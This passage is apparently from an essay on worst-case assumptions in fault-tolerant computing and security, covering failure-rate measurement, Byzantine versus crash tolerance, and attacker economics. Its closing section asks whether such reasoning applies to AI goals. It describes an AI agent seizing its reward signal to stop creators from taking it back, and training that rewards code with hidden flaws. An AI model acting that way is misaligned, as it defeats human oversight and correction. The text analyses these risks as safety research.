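For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability, is about 3/*N*. If the true probability were any higher, a perfect record would have had less than a 5% chance. After 1,000 trials without failure, the bound is about 0.3%. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for about three billion hours, or roughly 342,000 years, without a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would need about 34 years.

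Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made a similar calculation at NASA for a slightly different requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a tester should expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for a single failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They added that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely use more than ten copies.

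Finding and fixing bugs does not solve this problem. Butler and Finelli studied a program that failed on 98% of inputs after testers had removed one bug and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If the improvement continued at the same pace, the testers would need to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years, because each fix makes failures rarer and the testers have to wait longer to see the next one.

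Engineers can sometimes calculate a failure rate they cannot observe. If three processors each fail once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a trillion. SIFT's designers relied on this reasoning for hardware. It doesn't apply to software mistakes, even when separate teams write different versions of a program, because the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. To measure how often the versions fail together, engineers would again need an impossibly long test.

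Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian route. They considered an observer who starts with no knowledge of a program's failure rate and then sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it runs for at least another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing. An observer could start with more confidence, but would need evidence to justify it. If someone requires an even chance of a million hours without failure but tests for only a thousand, nearly all of their final confidence comes from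 what they believed before the test.

Littlewood and Strigini thought the aircraft figure reasonable, though such requirements can look absurdly strict. At one critical failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft may have many critical systems.

An experienced engineer's intuition rests on far less evidence than a formal test does. Driscoll estimates that a typical designer, 20 years into a career, has less than 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with real systems. When such a designer says that a failure cannot happen, it means that the designer has not seen it in those 5,000 hours. By the 3/*N* rule, 5,000 hours without the failure rule out only rates above about one in 1,700 hours, which is 600,000 times the permitted rate for a flight computer. The fleet of any popular aircraft model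 flies more than 5,000 hours within a few days. A careful designer could work a whole career without seeing a failure like the crack that turned a Space Shuttle's diode into a capacitor.

The impossibility of measurement is a reason to assume the worst only when the requirement is very strict. If a designer can tolerate one failure in a thousand trials, about 3,000 trials without failure are enough to show that the system meets the requirement.

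People also disagree about what follows when measurement is impossible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reported that some respected practitioners reject probabilities for design faults altogether, while others had used arguments like Littlewood and Strigini's to defend certifying software without any such figure. They disagreed with both groups. They argued that a calculation showing little ground for confidence in a system before it enters service is useful and should inform the decision whether to deploy it. SIFT's designers could avoid the question only because they found a design that tolerated the fault.

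### One argument covers every behaviour

A failed processor that sends a 32-bit number to each of three others can send any of 2⁹⁶ combinations, or about 8 × 10²⁸. To estimate the probability of disaster, an analyst would need to know how likely the harmful combinations were. Lamport and colleagues' proof covers every combination and uses none of these probabilities. A cryptographic definition that refers to every polynomial-time adversary likewise covers all the methods of attack available to such adversaries, including those nobody has invented, without using the probability of any of them.

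Assuming the worst is often less work than estimating its probability, and it gives a stronger result. Shannon similarly remarked that his assumption made the mathematics tractable. These are reasons of convenience, and they do not suggest that the worst behaviour is at all likely.

It also depends on having a proof. Network defenders who assume a breach have no proof that their segments and access rules will contain every intruder, so they still have to think about particular routes of attack. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a proof may contain a mistake, and that it applies to a formal description of the system, which may differ from the actual system.

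### The precaution is cheap beside the loss

If a precaution costs *c* and would certainly prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth buying when the probability of that loss is greater than *c*/*L*. For a precaution that costs £1,000 and a loss of £10 million, the threshold is one in 10,000. The buyer does not need to know whether the probability is 1% or 20%, because both are above the threshold.

Using a longer cryptographic key often takes little extra computation. A fourth clock in a flight computer adds more expense, but not much compared with the loss of an airliner full of passengers. For a small firm that would have to replace its computers, however, the precaution may cost more than any loss it has suffered.

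Unlike an argument from a proof, this one still needs a probability, though only a rough one, and it fails if the probability is below the threshold. A passage quoted in *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1*, on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, makes that objection about terrorism. It compares the danger terrorism poses to Americans with that of home appliances, which kill about 200 people a year in the United States, and concludes that the damage outside war zones does not justify a large increase in spending. Deaths from terrorism in the United States and Canada would have to rise 35-fold to reach an annual risk of 1 in 100,000, the level at which it says a risk starts to become unacceptable by established conventions.

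That comparison is a fair challenge to anyone who calls a precaution cheap without saying what it costs. But the deaths occurred while airports and governments already had defences in place, and attackers respond to defences. The figures are therefore better evidence about whether to spend more on defences than about what would happen if the existing ones were removed.

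## What the assumption costs, and where likelihood returns

A designer can assume an adversary without estimating how likely one is, but still has to estimate how likely it is to stay within the assumed limits. All three conventions set such limits: the enemy doesn't have the key, fewer than a third of the generals are traitors (if messages are unsigned), and the intruder controls only part of the network.

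Designers accept these limits because they judge that an adversary is unlikely to exceed them, not because logic requires them. SIFT's designers made that judgement about their processors, and Kerckhoffs made it about memorised keys. But an enemy who captures a codebook may also capture an officer who remembers the key, and nothing in the generals' problem limits the number of traitors.

Tolerating more traitors costs money. An engineer who uses four computers to tolerate one traitor has decided that two traitors at once are too unlikely to justify buying three more computers.

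Cryptographers make such compromises too. *Attacker Models and Assumption Coverage*, by Freiling and Armknecht, summarises a discussion comparing cryptography with fault tolerance at a research seminar on security failures. The security researchers admitted that they usually prefer worst-case assumptions but often use weaker ones, so the claim that cryptography always assumes the worst is not really true.

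### Assumption coverage

David Powell, of the French research laboratory LAAS-CNRS, gave this kind of judgement a name in 1992. *Assumption coverage* is the probability that a design assumption holds in the real system. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, relates it to dependability as follows, where X is the assumption:

Pr(correct in reality) = Pr(correct if X holds) × Pr(X holds) + ε

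The last term, ε, is the chance that X is false and the system happens to work anyway. A designer cannot count on that, because a proof that assumes X does not cover the case where X is false. If we leave ε out, the probability that the system behaves correctly is roughly the product of the other two terms.

A proof can raise the first term to one, but it doesn't change the coverage. If a protocol is certain to work when at most one computer fails, and at most one fails in 999 missions out of 1,000, the proof supports a claim of 99.9% reliability and no more.

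The formula also applies to a cipher. Suppose an attacker without the key has a one-in-a-trillion chance of reading an organisation's messages this year, and one organisation in a thousand loses its key in a year. The messages then have about a 99.9% chance of staying secret. A better cipher would barely change that figure, so the organisation would improve secrecy more by protecting its key.

Freiling and Armknecht point out that in fault tolerance, engineers can often measure the quantities that coverage depends on, such as how often components fail or bits flip in memory. In security, an expert usually sets the assumption and has to keep checking it, because it can suddenly stop holding. Attackers may also respond to the defence, so estimates of coverage, like estimates of attack probability, can go out of date.

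Powell also ranks assumptions by how much they permit. Arbitrary (Byzantine) failures include crashes, so assuming them gives at least as much coverage as assuming only crashes. Its coverage is 1, because no behaviour could violate the assumption. But coverage is only one of the two terms, and the precautions that raise it can lower the other, so full coverage alone doesn't justify always assuming Byzantine faults.

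### Two units or four

Powell's example is a system whose units each fail once in five years on average, and which has to work for ten hours. Five years is 43,800 hours, so the chance that a given unit fails during the mission is

*q* = 10 / 43,800 ≈ 0.000228

Take first a system of four units that tolerates one arbitrary fault. If one unit fails, the three others can outvote it, whatever it does. The system fails if two units fail. Four units form six pairs, and each pair fails with probability *q*², provided that failures are independent. The chance of system failure is therefore about

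6*q*² ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷

or one mission in 3.2 million.

Now take two units that tolerate one crash. If one stops, the other carries on alone. This system can fail in two ways. Both units may fail, with probability *q*². Or one unit may fail without stopping and send out wrong results, in which case there is no third unit to show which of the two is right. If *c* is the share of failures that are crashes, the chance of that is about 2*q*(1 − *c*), since either unit could be the one that fails. The total is

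*q*² + 2*q*(1 − *c*)

The result depends heavily on *c*:

| Share of failures that are crashes | Chance that the two-unit system fails | Compared with four units |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 15 times as high |
| 99.9% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 times as high |
| 99.99% | 9.8 × 10⁻⁸ | about a third |
| 100% | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ | a sixth |

The two designs are equally dependable when *q*² + 2*q*(1 − *c*) = 6*q*², which gives 1 − *c* = 2.5*q*, or about 0.00057. So the two-unit system is more dependable if more than about 99.94% of failures are crashes.

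The four-unit system rests on an assumption that cannot be false, but it can still be less dependable than a two-unit system because it has twice as many units that might break and tolerates only one failure. Powell concludes that permissive assumptions bring higher coverage but "not necessarily higher dependability".

Extra hardware can also make a system less reliable if its designer assumes that units fail only by crashing. Three units that tolerate two crashes fail with a probability of about 3*q*(1 − *c*), because any of the three may fail without stopping. If 99.9% of failures are crashes, that comes to 6.8 × 10⁻⁷, against 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ for two units. The third unit protects against a second crash, which was already very unlikely, but it may also send out wrong results.

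An engineer can choose the four-unit design without any evidence about *c*, but to choose the two-unit design on this basis, they have to know that *c* is above 99.94%. By the 3/*N* rule, they would need to examine about 5,300 failures and find that every one was a crash. If each unit fails once every five years, a manufacturer with 1,000 units in service would wait about 26 years for that many failures. An operator of 100,000 servers with the same failure rate would see 20,000 failures a year and have enough in about three months, provided somebody diagnosed each one.

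### What builders of critical systems chose

The difficulty of proving such a figure was a large part of the case for Byzantine fault tolerance in aircraft. *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* made that case in 1994. Lala and Harper wrote it at the Draper Laboratory, which built Byzantine-tolerant computers. They consider a computer that may fail at most once in a billion hours. It is made of channels, which are complete computers with their own power supplies and clocks, and each channel fails about once in 10,000 hours. In the traditional method, engineers list the likely ways a channel could fail and design a remedy for each. They then have to convince an inspector that fewer than one in 100,000 of the faults that occur in service would defeat those remedies.

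Lala and Harper describe this work as tedious and extremely expensive, and say that validating a critical system costs far more than designing and building it. For a Byzantine-tolerant computer, the inspector instead checks a few definite properties: the number of separate channels, how they are connected, how closely their clocks agree, and how they exchange data. Since critical systems usually had three or four channels already, Lala and Harper thought the savings in analysis would be many times the cost of a modest rearrangement and a few extra protocols. They had an interest in saying so, and they give no prices, but their argument is plausible. It runs against the usual complaint about cost, because in their case assuming the worst was cheaper than establishing what was likely.

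They also respond to the complaint that such systems are overdesigned because strange failures do not occur in real life. In their experience, odd and unanticipated failures happen too often to dismiss. This is a claim about likelihood, though a much looser one than the traditional method requires, and the Space Shuttle's cracked diode later gave it some support.

Even in aerospace, builders did not choose Byzantine tolerance everywhere:

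- Jet engines typically had two control computers. If one failed, the engine shut down in flight, which was acceptable up to about once in a million hours because the aircraft had other engines.
- The Space Shuttle came close to full Byzantine tolerance, but its computers used the necessary two-round exchange only for inputs that the designers considered critical. The theory requires it for all of them.
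- The US Navy's Seawolf submarine, which an error by the steering computer could endanger directly, was to have a Byzantine-tolerant computer with four channels.
- The Apollo command and lunar modules each had a single guidance computer, because a second would have weighed too much. The builders relied on simple circuits and strict quality control, and recorded no permanent failure in over 100,000 hours of operation.

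The Apollo record gives a reason to doubt that engineers must always make the most pessimistic fault assumption when lives are at stake. But it doesn't show that one computer would be enough for an airliner. By the 3/*N* rule, 100,000 hours without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one in 33,000 hours, and the requirement for airliners is one in a billion hours.

Builders can also improve *c* itself. A *self-checking* unit monitors its own results and shuts down when it finds an error, which turns many arbitrary failures into crashes. Powell describes three configurations of GUARDS, a European design of the late 1990s for spacecraft, railways and nuclear propulsion. Four units could tolerate an arbitrary fault with ordinary messages, three could if each message carried an authentication code, and two self-checking units were enough if the designer assumed that they would fail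 only by crashing. PADRE, a system for automated railways, used pairs of self-checking units throughout.

MAFTIA, a project on internet security, had to deal with intruders as well as defects. Its designers assumed that an ordinary computer in the system might do anything, but gave each one a small tamperproof component that they assumed could fail only by crashing. This approach concentrates the work on coverage in a component small enough to protect.

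### Data centres and blockchains

Most data centres use protocols that tolerate only crashes, such as Paxos and Raft. These need three machines to survive the loss of one, because the remaining two still form a majority, and a minority cut off from the others cannot make decisions. One company owns all the machines and can usually correct mistakes afterwards. Lala and Harper similarly observed that banks, airlines and telephone companies mainly want their computers to keep running. This is because audits can find wrong transactions, staff can reverse them, and customers can be credited for failed calls, whereas a wrong rudder movement on an aircraft cannot be undone.

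Another objection to Byzantine protocols used to be that they were too slow. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, showed that they need not be. They built a network file service that kept four copies and tolerated a Byzantine fault in one of them. In their benchmark, it was only 3% slower than a standard service without replication. It still needed the fourth machine and a more complicated protocol that engineers had to program without mistakes. Most data centre operators continued to assume that machines would fail only by crashing.

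Two well-known outages show the risk they accepted. In July 2008, Amazon's storage service S3 was unavailable for several hours. According to Amazon, a handful of messages between its servers had a single wrong bit, which left them readable but made their information about the system's state false. This information spread until the servers were spending almost all their time exchanging it, and Amazon had to stop them, clear the system's state and start again. Amazon had used checksums to detect damage to customers' files, but not to these internal messages. It responded by adding checksums to the messages, so that a server would reject a damaged one. Such a checksum turns a damaged message into a missing one, which a crash-tolerant system can handle.

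In November 2020, a partly broken network switch at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, disrupted communication among three machines running Raft. One machine could not reach the leader, although the third could reach both. The machine cut off from the leader kept calling elections for a new one, and the group could not settle on a leader. Customers had trouble with Cloudflare's control panel and programming interface for more than six hours. Cloudflare's engineers called it a Byzantine failure because the machines had conflicting views of which others were working. More precisely, the switch lost messages but did not falsify them, which specialists class as an *omission fault*, between a crash and a Byzantine fault. None of the three machines had stopped, so a designer who had planned only for stopped machines would not have prepared for this failure.

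These incidents show that data centres suffer faults other than crashes, but not that the operators chose badly. That depends on how common such faults are compared with the failures that crash-tolerant protocols handle without an outage, and on the resources the alternative would have required. A Byzantine protocol would not necessarily have prevented either outage, and in Amazon's case, adding a few bytes to each message was a repair with far less overhead.

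Blockchains are the main systems outside aerospace whose builders regularly assume Byzantine faults. Strangers run the computers that maintain a blockchain's shared record, and any of them could profit by falsifying it, so the assumption that a participant will at worst switch off their machine would have very low coverage.

### Assumptions between a crash and a traitor

Some researchers have looked for assumptions that fit a particular setting better than either extreme. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) considers services that run on their members' own computers, such as a backup scheme in which people store copies of one another's files. Every member has a reason to cheat by storing files with others and quietly deleting their files in return. If most members cheat, far more than a third of the computers are faulty, and the usual Byzantine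 guarantee no longer applies.

The name BAR comes from the three kinds of participant in the model. *Byzantine* participants may do anything, for any reason. *Altruistic* participants follow the protocol even when it leaves them worse off. *Rational* participants depart from it only if they gain by doing so. The designer still assumes a limit on the number of Byzantine participants, but allows everyone else to be selfish and arranges the protocol so that selfish participants do best by following it. The designer must therefore judge what participants want. Someone who would delete other people's files out of spite is Byzantine and counts towards the limit.

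*XFT* (Liu, Viotti and colleagues, 2016) questions a different part of the usual assumption. Byzantine protocols for networks like the internet assume an adversary can control the faulty machines and delay messages between all the good ones at the same time. The paper argues that allowing for this makes the protocols resource-intensive, and that many practitioners consider the combination irrelevant to them. XFT, short for cross fault tolerance, does not protect against the worst combinations of faults. It needs no more machines than a crash-tolerant protocol, so three machines can tolerate one fault. If one machine sends false messages, the system stays correct as long as the other two work correctly and can reach each other in time. It has no such guarantee if a slow network separates those two. When no machine sends false messages, the system is as reliable as an ordinary crash-tolerant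 one.

XFT assumes that severe network delays rarely occur while machines are sending false messages. That seems reasonable for a company whose machines are in distant cities, where a corrupted disk in one place has little to do with a congested line in another. The assumption is unsafe against an attacker who can cause both at once.

### Attackers who have to make a profit

Some security researchers object that worst-case assumptions exaggerate the danger for most people. Florêncio and Herley (2011) begin *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* by noting that most internet users choose poor passwords, reuse them across accounts and ignore warnings, yet estimates at the time put the share of users who had an account hijacked in a year below 5%. This is puzzling if security is only as strong as its weakest link, as people often say.

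Florêncio and Herley explain this by the attacker's costs. Suppose that finding out the name of someone's dog takes $2 worth of work, and that one name in a thousand opens a bank account from which a thief can take $500. Each attempt brings in 50 cents on average, for a net loss of $1.50, so a thief who made a business of this would lose money even though it occasionally works.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, traces the exaggeration to a threat model with one defender and one attacker, who tries every attack until something works. Against such an attacker, blocking every attack is necessary and sufficient. But the model cannot be true of all two billion users, because even if there were two million attackers, each would have a thousand users to deal with. Herley adds that if every user had to block every attack, stopping all but one would be no better than stopping none,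 and nobody could say which precaution to take first. He grants that hardly anyone believes this when pressed, but he objects that security experts begin with the absolute rule, then soften it with vague advice to match the defence to the value of the asset, without saying when the rule stops applying.

An attacker motivated by money needs the average gain per attack to exceed the average cost, failures included. Herley divides attacks by how their costs grow with the number of victims. Sending a fraudulent email to twice as many people costs little more, so attackers can afford to send it to everyone, but mass emails are conspicuous and defenders soon respond. Researching each victim separately costs twice as much for twice as many victims, so the attacker has to choose them well, which Herley shows is hard.

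Suppose that one user in 10,000 is worth attacking, and that the attacker breaks even if one attack in 20 succeeds. The attacker then needs some visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among the rest:

(1/20) / (1/10,000) = 500

For comparison, Herley cites figures for mammograms, a test developed over decades of research. They give a positive result for 94% of women with cancer and 6.5% of women without it, so a positive result is about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer. An attacker with an equally good test would find one worthwhile victim in about 690 attempts and lose money on the rest.

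A thief who gets into an account must also get the money out. Banks can reverse a fraudulent transfer once they discover it, so thieves recruit money mules, who accept the transfer and send the money on in a way that can't be reversed. Each mule is useful only once or twice. Herley reports that a network of hijacked computers responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million.

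Herley himself considers the traditional model appropriate where users need high assurance, which is the main limit of this analysis. His argument concerns criminals who want money from ordinary users, and has little bearing on a spy who wants one particular document. The average user's safety from criminals also does not extend to conspicuous targets, such as a bank's chief executive. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that attackers who spend effort on each victim have to look for people of well above average value, and that this value must be visible and concentrated in few hands.

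The costs can also change. Herley mentioned ransomware only as a possible strategy that works best against people without good backups. It has since become a regular business, in which the victim pays the attacker directly and no money mule has to empty a bank account. In *Failure got cheap*, the blogger lucavauda describes a May 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues on how large language models may change the calculation. In its simplified model, an attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and writing a program to exploit it. If a little-used program has 2,000 users, each worth $10 to a thief, an attack that costs $50,000 to develop loses $30,000, but one that costs $5,000 makes $15,000. On this view, obscure software was safe because attacking it took too much work, and it stops being safe when a machine can do that work cheaply.

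Carlini and colleagues accept Herley's reasoning and dispute only how long his numbers will stay accurate. A defender who relied on those numbers would have to keep checking them. Blocking the attack would remove that need, which is an advantage of worst-case design, but it has to be weighed against the resources spent blocking attacks that never become profitable.

### Claims that no observation can refute

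Herley's other objection, in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), concerns evidence. We can observe that a system is insecure when someone breaks into it, but we can never observe that it is secure, because a break-in may still come. So nobody can refute the claim that some precaution is *necessary* for security, because they would have to show that a system is secure without it. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but even this does not refute the claim that such passwords are unsafe.

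The asymmetry affects threat models directly. When a designer wrongly assumes that attackers cannot do something, the first successful attack exposes the mistake, but no event ever exposes the mistake of assuming an ability they lack. New discoveries therefore lead designers to add abilities to the assumed adversary and hardly ever to remove any, so the list of precautions grows.

Herley's best example of the result is the advice to use a different password for every account. Someone with 100 accounts and reasonably strong random passwords would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which he compares to memorising the first 1,362 digits of π. Each password protects against a real danger, but people cannot remember them all without help. Experts also don't agree on which advice to drop. Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts who differed greatly on which advice to users mattered most.

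Herley accepts much of the natural reply that a precaution can be worthwhile even if it never appears to make a difference. Lifeboats make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. An attacker may ignore one weakness only because another is easier to exploit. If an attack strikes one user in a million each year, researchers would have to follow millions of people for several years to find out whether a defence against it works.

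He answers that advocates should state the conditions under which a precaution would make an observable difference. The claim "long passwords are necessary" can't be tested, but the claim "if thieves copy the file of scrambled passwords, they will open fewer of the accounts with long ones" can, because such thefts happen and someone can count the accounts. A condition such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" does not help, since an advocate can always say that the attacker was not motivated enough. Herley and Pieters (2015), in *If you were attacked, you'd be sorry*, treat such counterfactuals as a distinct type of security argument.

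Engineers can sometimes create the condition themselves, as the Swedish researchers did when they bombarded a TTP/C chip with ions. A company can also hire testers to act as intruders. Such a test can show that a defence fails under the condition, or that it withstands what the testers tried. It doesn't measure how often the condition arises, so it cannot show whether the defence is worth buying.

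Some engineers distrust the alternative, judging by likelihood, even more. Driscoll quotes Michael Holloway of NASA, who concluded from studies of accidents that nearly all of them result from someone misjudging how likely something was. This is a serious warning for anyone building a flight computer. It is weaker evidence about estimates in general, because accident investigators see only the cases in which something went wrong, and not the many possible failures that engineers judged too unlikely to plan for and that never happened.

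An organisation with a limited budget cannot adopt every precaution that some conceivable attack would justify, so it must choose between them even if it refuses to estimate how likely the attacks are. Herley points out that critics of risk analysis complain about the lack of good probabilities for attacks, but that people choosing between untestable precautions end up comparing how plausible the underlying assumptions seem. They are still judging likelihood, without writing down a number that anyone could check.

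How much a mistaken assumption wastes depends partly on whether it requires effort once or continually. Herley's example of one-off effort is Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret key over a line that others are listening to. If something simpler turned out to be enough, most of the waste would be the initial effort of analysing and programming the method. Password rules take a little of every user's time for as long as they last, so if they are unnecessary, the total time wasted grows every year.

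## Whether the reasons extend to an AI system's goals

The best-known case for treating computer security as a precedent for AI safety is a fictional dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (Yudkowsky, 2017). In it, Coral, a security professional, explains to Amber, a philanthropist, why secure software is so hard to write. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also applies Coral's advice to advanced AI in the dialogue.

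### Optimisation without an enemy

Coral imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. Perhaps 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program do something its designer never intended. At a billion random inputs per second, the program would run for about 10²²⁹¹ seconds on average before receiving one of these, which is longer than the universe will last. But an attacker who understands the program may find one on purpose.

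Amber concludes that security is hard because the attacker may be cleverer than the programmer. Coral says this is almost right, but that the "optimization part" matters more than the adversary. A force that systematically selects for particular outcomes can reach states of the program that nobody imagined. A human attacker is one such force, and a powerful AI system searching for ways to achieve its objective could be another, whatever that objective is.

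Coral recommends relying on fewer assumptions. A programmer with what Yudkowsky calls "ordinary paranoia" worries that someone will steal the password file, so he encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere. A better programmer stores only a *hash* of each password, a number that a computer can easily calculate from the password but cannot feasibly turn back into it. The computer can still check the password a user types, and the programmer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the file.

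Yudkowsky applied the same rule to an AI system that improves itself overnight while nobody is watching. When someone told him that such a system was unlikely to gain power that quickly, he replied that programmers should not have to guess. The system should measure its own progress and, after a fixed amount, suspend itself until a person has checked it. This works whether the progress takes a month or a millisecond. Like the SIFT team, he did not want safety to depend on an unknown quantity. But the unknown quantity here is how fast the system improves, and the example requires no assumption about its goals.

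Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a page from an online reference work on mathematics and AI, addresses goals more directly. It accepts that an AI system should not be an adversary if everything goes right, but calls this a large "if". Its central example is AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent that always picks the action leading to the most reward. Hutter imagined that the agent's creators would train it by controlling the reward signal. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing the signal and making sure that nobody ever took it back. AIXI counts as misaligned even though it bears no one ill will, because its creators would reject this goal and it could seriously harm them in pursuing it.

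The cryptographer Bruce Schneier distinguished between cryptography that stops your kid sister from reading your files and cryptography that stops major governments. Arbital adds a third kind, security against a superintelligence, and describes it as unobtainable. Arbital therefore concludes that the first line of defence should be an AI system that does not want to cause harm, with any containment as a backup.

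Arbital's "Omni Test" is whether a proposed system would do harm if it knew everything and could do anything. It tests the system's goals under a worst-case assumption about capability. Engineers who assume misalignment instead make the worst-case assumption about goals, then test whether limits on the system's capability and access are enough to prevent harm. Proponents of either approach can appeal to computer security, but these two texts support the first more directly.

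### Whether training thinks back

Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, rejects the comparison with computer security when the task is giving an AI system good values. Computer security involves an intelligent opponent who looks for flaws in the defence, whereas training is a mathematical procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors, and it does not study the developers or plan around them. Pope accepts that a misaligned system, once created, would be "thinking back", and that its developers would then need to think like security engineers.

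He also argues that researchers have made great progress in getting models to learn what developers mean instead of exploiting loopholes. One of his examples is the language model RoBERTa. After a little pretraining on text, it learned new tasks through superficial shortcuts, but after more pretraining it tended to use linguistic rules instead. Similarly, OpenAI's training pushed GPT-3 very hard towards predicting text accurately, yet the model does not behave as though it wanted text that was easy to predict.

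Critics of this view answer that training still searches an enormous space of possible programs for one that performs well on the training data. If most of the programs that perform well have the wrong goals, developers need a security engineer's care when they choose the data and the measure of success. Both sides agree that training is not trying to deceive anyone, but they disagree about how many of the ways to train a powerful system would produce a misaligned one. That is a question of likelihood, and designers assume an adversary so that they don't have to answer such questions.

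A user of the forum LessWrong called quetzal_rainbow tried to get round the question in *Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From?*, and a longer version of the argument, *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, followed in February 2024. The argument has four steps:

1. The case that a system is safe rests on assumptions. If they are all true, and together they are sufficient, the system is safe.
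2. The developers are therefore in danger only if an assumption is false.
3. A learning system's first task is to work out what is true and what is false.
4. The better it learns, the more surely a false assumption will cause trouble. The developers would then prefer a less capable system, which puts them in an adversarial position.

The last step needs more support, because a system can know about a weakness without exploiting it. A cashier may know that the vault's alarm is broken and never think of robbing the bank. A commenter on the longer version made this objection and added that an intelligent system might tell people about the weakness. Harm also doesn't require understanding, since a nuclear reactor built on a false assumption can do great harm without understanding anything.

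A system's discovery of a weakness leads to harm only if the system has some objective that the weakness helps it achieve. The objective need not be hostile. Noah Topper points out that companies in the Soviet Union gamed their production targets because this was the simplest way to meet them, not because they hated the government.

Training can also exploit a weakness that the system has not noticed. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* describes developers who reward a model for good code and penalise any security flaws they find. Suppose that, of every 100 programs the model writes, 50 are sound, 40 have flaws that reviewers catch and 10 have flaws they miss. If the developers reward only programs that pass review, 10 of the 60 rewarded programs, or about 17%, have hidden flaws. If flawed programs also run faster, further training may favour them. The developers would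 then have taught the model to write code with hidden flaws, although neither they nor the model had that aim.

People also disagree about how actively a system would look for weaknesses. In a thought experiment that LessWrong users have debated, developers train an agent to make diamonds, but its concept of a diamond is slightly wrong and includes a fake that is easier to make. If the agent searches through every possible plan for the one with the highest score, it will find the fakes. Sceptics reply that a capable agent would not plan this way, because training rewarded it for thoughts that led to real diamonds, such as studying geology, and never for looking for things that its concept wrongly counts as diamonds. On the first view, an agent acts like an adversary towards any imprecise instruction, even if nobody gave it a harmful goal, whereas the sceptics think it does so only if its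 training taught it to.

The defence of the four-step argument is that the most important assumptions are about the learner itself. Developers might assume, for example, that a model trained only to predict text will not learn to make long-term plans. If that is false, the model may have goals they did not expect. But this assumption is the one in dispute, so the argument cannot rest on its being false. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* adds that people know so little about how a superintelligence would work that some of their assumptions are very likely to be wrong. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the assumptions about goals are among them.

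A commenter on the Arbital page distinguishes an assumption about strategy from one about goals. The commenter calls it "pretty defensible" to assume conservatively that a system built to maximise something may do so extremely well, but "considerably more speculative" to assume that training a system to do something impressive may produce a malicious superintelligence. A reply cites evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced humans, who have nothing resembling an explicit drive to do so. This shows that a search process can produce minds with aims other than the one it selected for. But it is a single case, and evolution had no developers who could examine the results and adjust the selection.

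### What the mindset costs

In another comment on the Arbital page, the commenter describes advice to adopt the security mindset as an implicit claim about how the burden of extra work compares with the harm from attacks. The commenter divides the known problems with methods for controlling AI into two groups. Some would probably stop anyone from using a method, for example because it makes AI systems 100 times as expensive to run. Others look troubling only to someone who thinks like a security engineer. The commenter worked mainly on the first group and thought that MIRI was most interested in the second. Either kind of problem could make a method fail, but a researcher who works on one has less time for the other.

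The commenter guessed that early cryptography faced a similar choice, and that its first task was to find ideas for a workable system of secure communication. Kerckhoffs's list partly supports this, since four of his six requirements concern practical use. The PKCS #1 standard also came into wide use before Bleichenbacher showed that it needed stronger encryption, but its users could then install patches. Developers can safely put workable ideas first only if their early failures are small enough to correct.

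Yudkowsky is less willing to wait. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to his dialogue, Coral calls it "serious business" to build a system so new that its makers must invent their own best practices.

Security engineers also have better evidence about which oddities deserve attention. OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, treats any bug that might crash it as a security hole. This is reasonable because attackers and researchers have turned thousands of similar bugs into working attacks. AI researchers have no comparable record of which strange behaviours lead to disaster. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, offers parables and analogies instead of evidence. The three are a party to the dispute,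 since they write that their critics accuse their work of endangering the world.

### The five reasons applied to goals and strategy

The reasons for making a worst-case assumption in security or fault tolerance can support an assumption about an AI system's strategy without supporting one about its goals.

| Reason | Does it support assuming harmful goals? | Does it support assuming the most damaging strategy? |
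|---|---|---|
| Hostile parties are known to exist | Weakly, for a single model | No |
| The adversary responds to the defence | No, although test results may mislead | Yes, if the system can learn about its safeguards |
| The permitted failure rate is too small to measure | Only when the stakes are very high | Yes, when the stakes are very high |
| One argument covers every behaviour | No, it makes the assumption unnecessary | Yes, where such an argument exists |
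| The precaution is cheap beside the loss | For cheap precautions | For cheap precautions |

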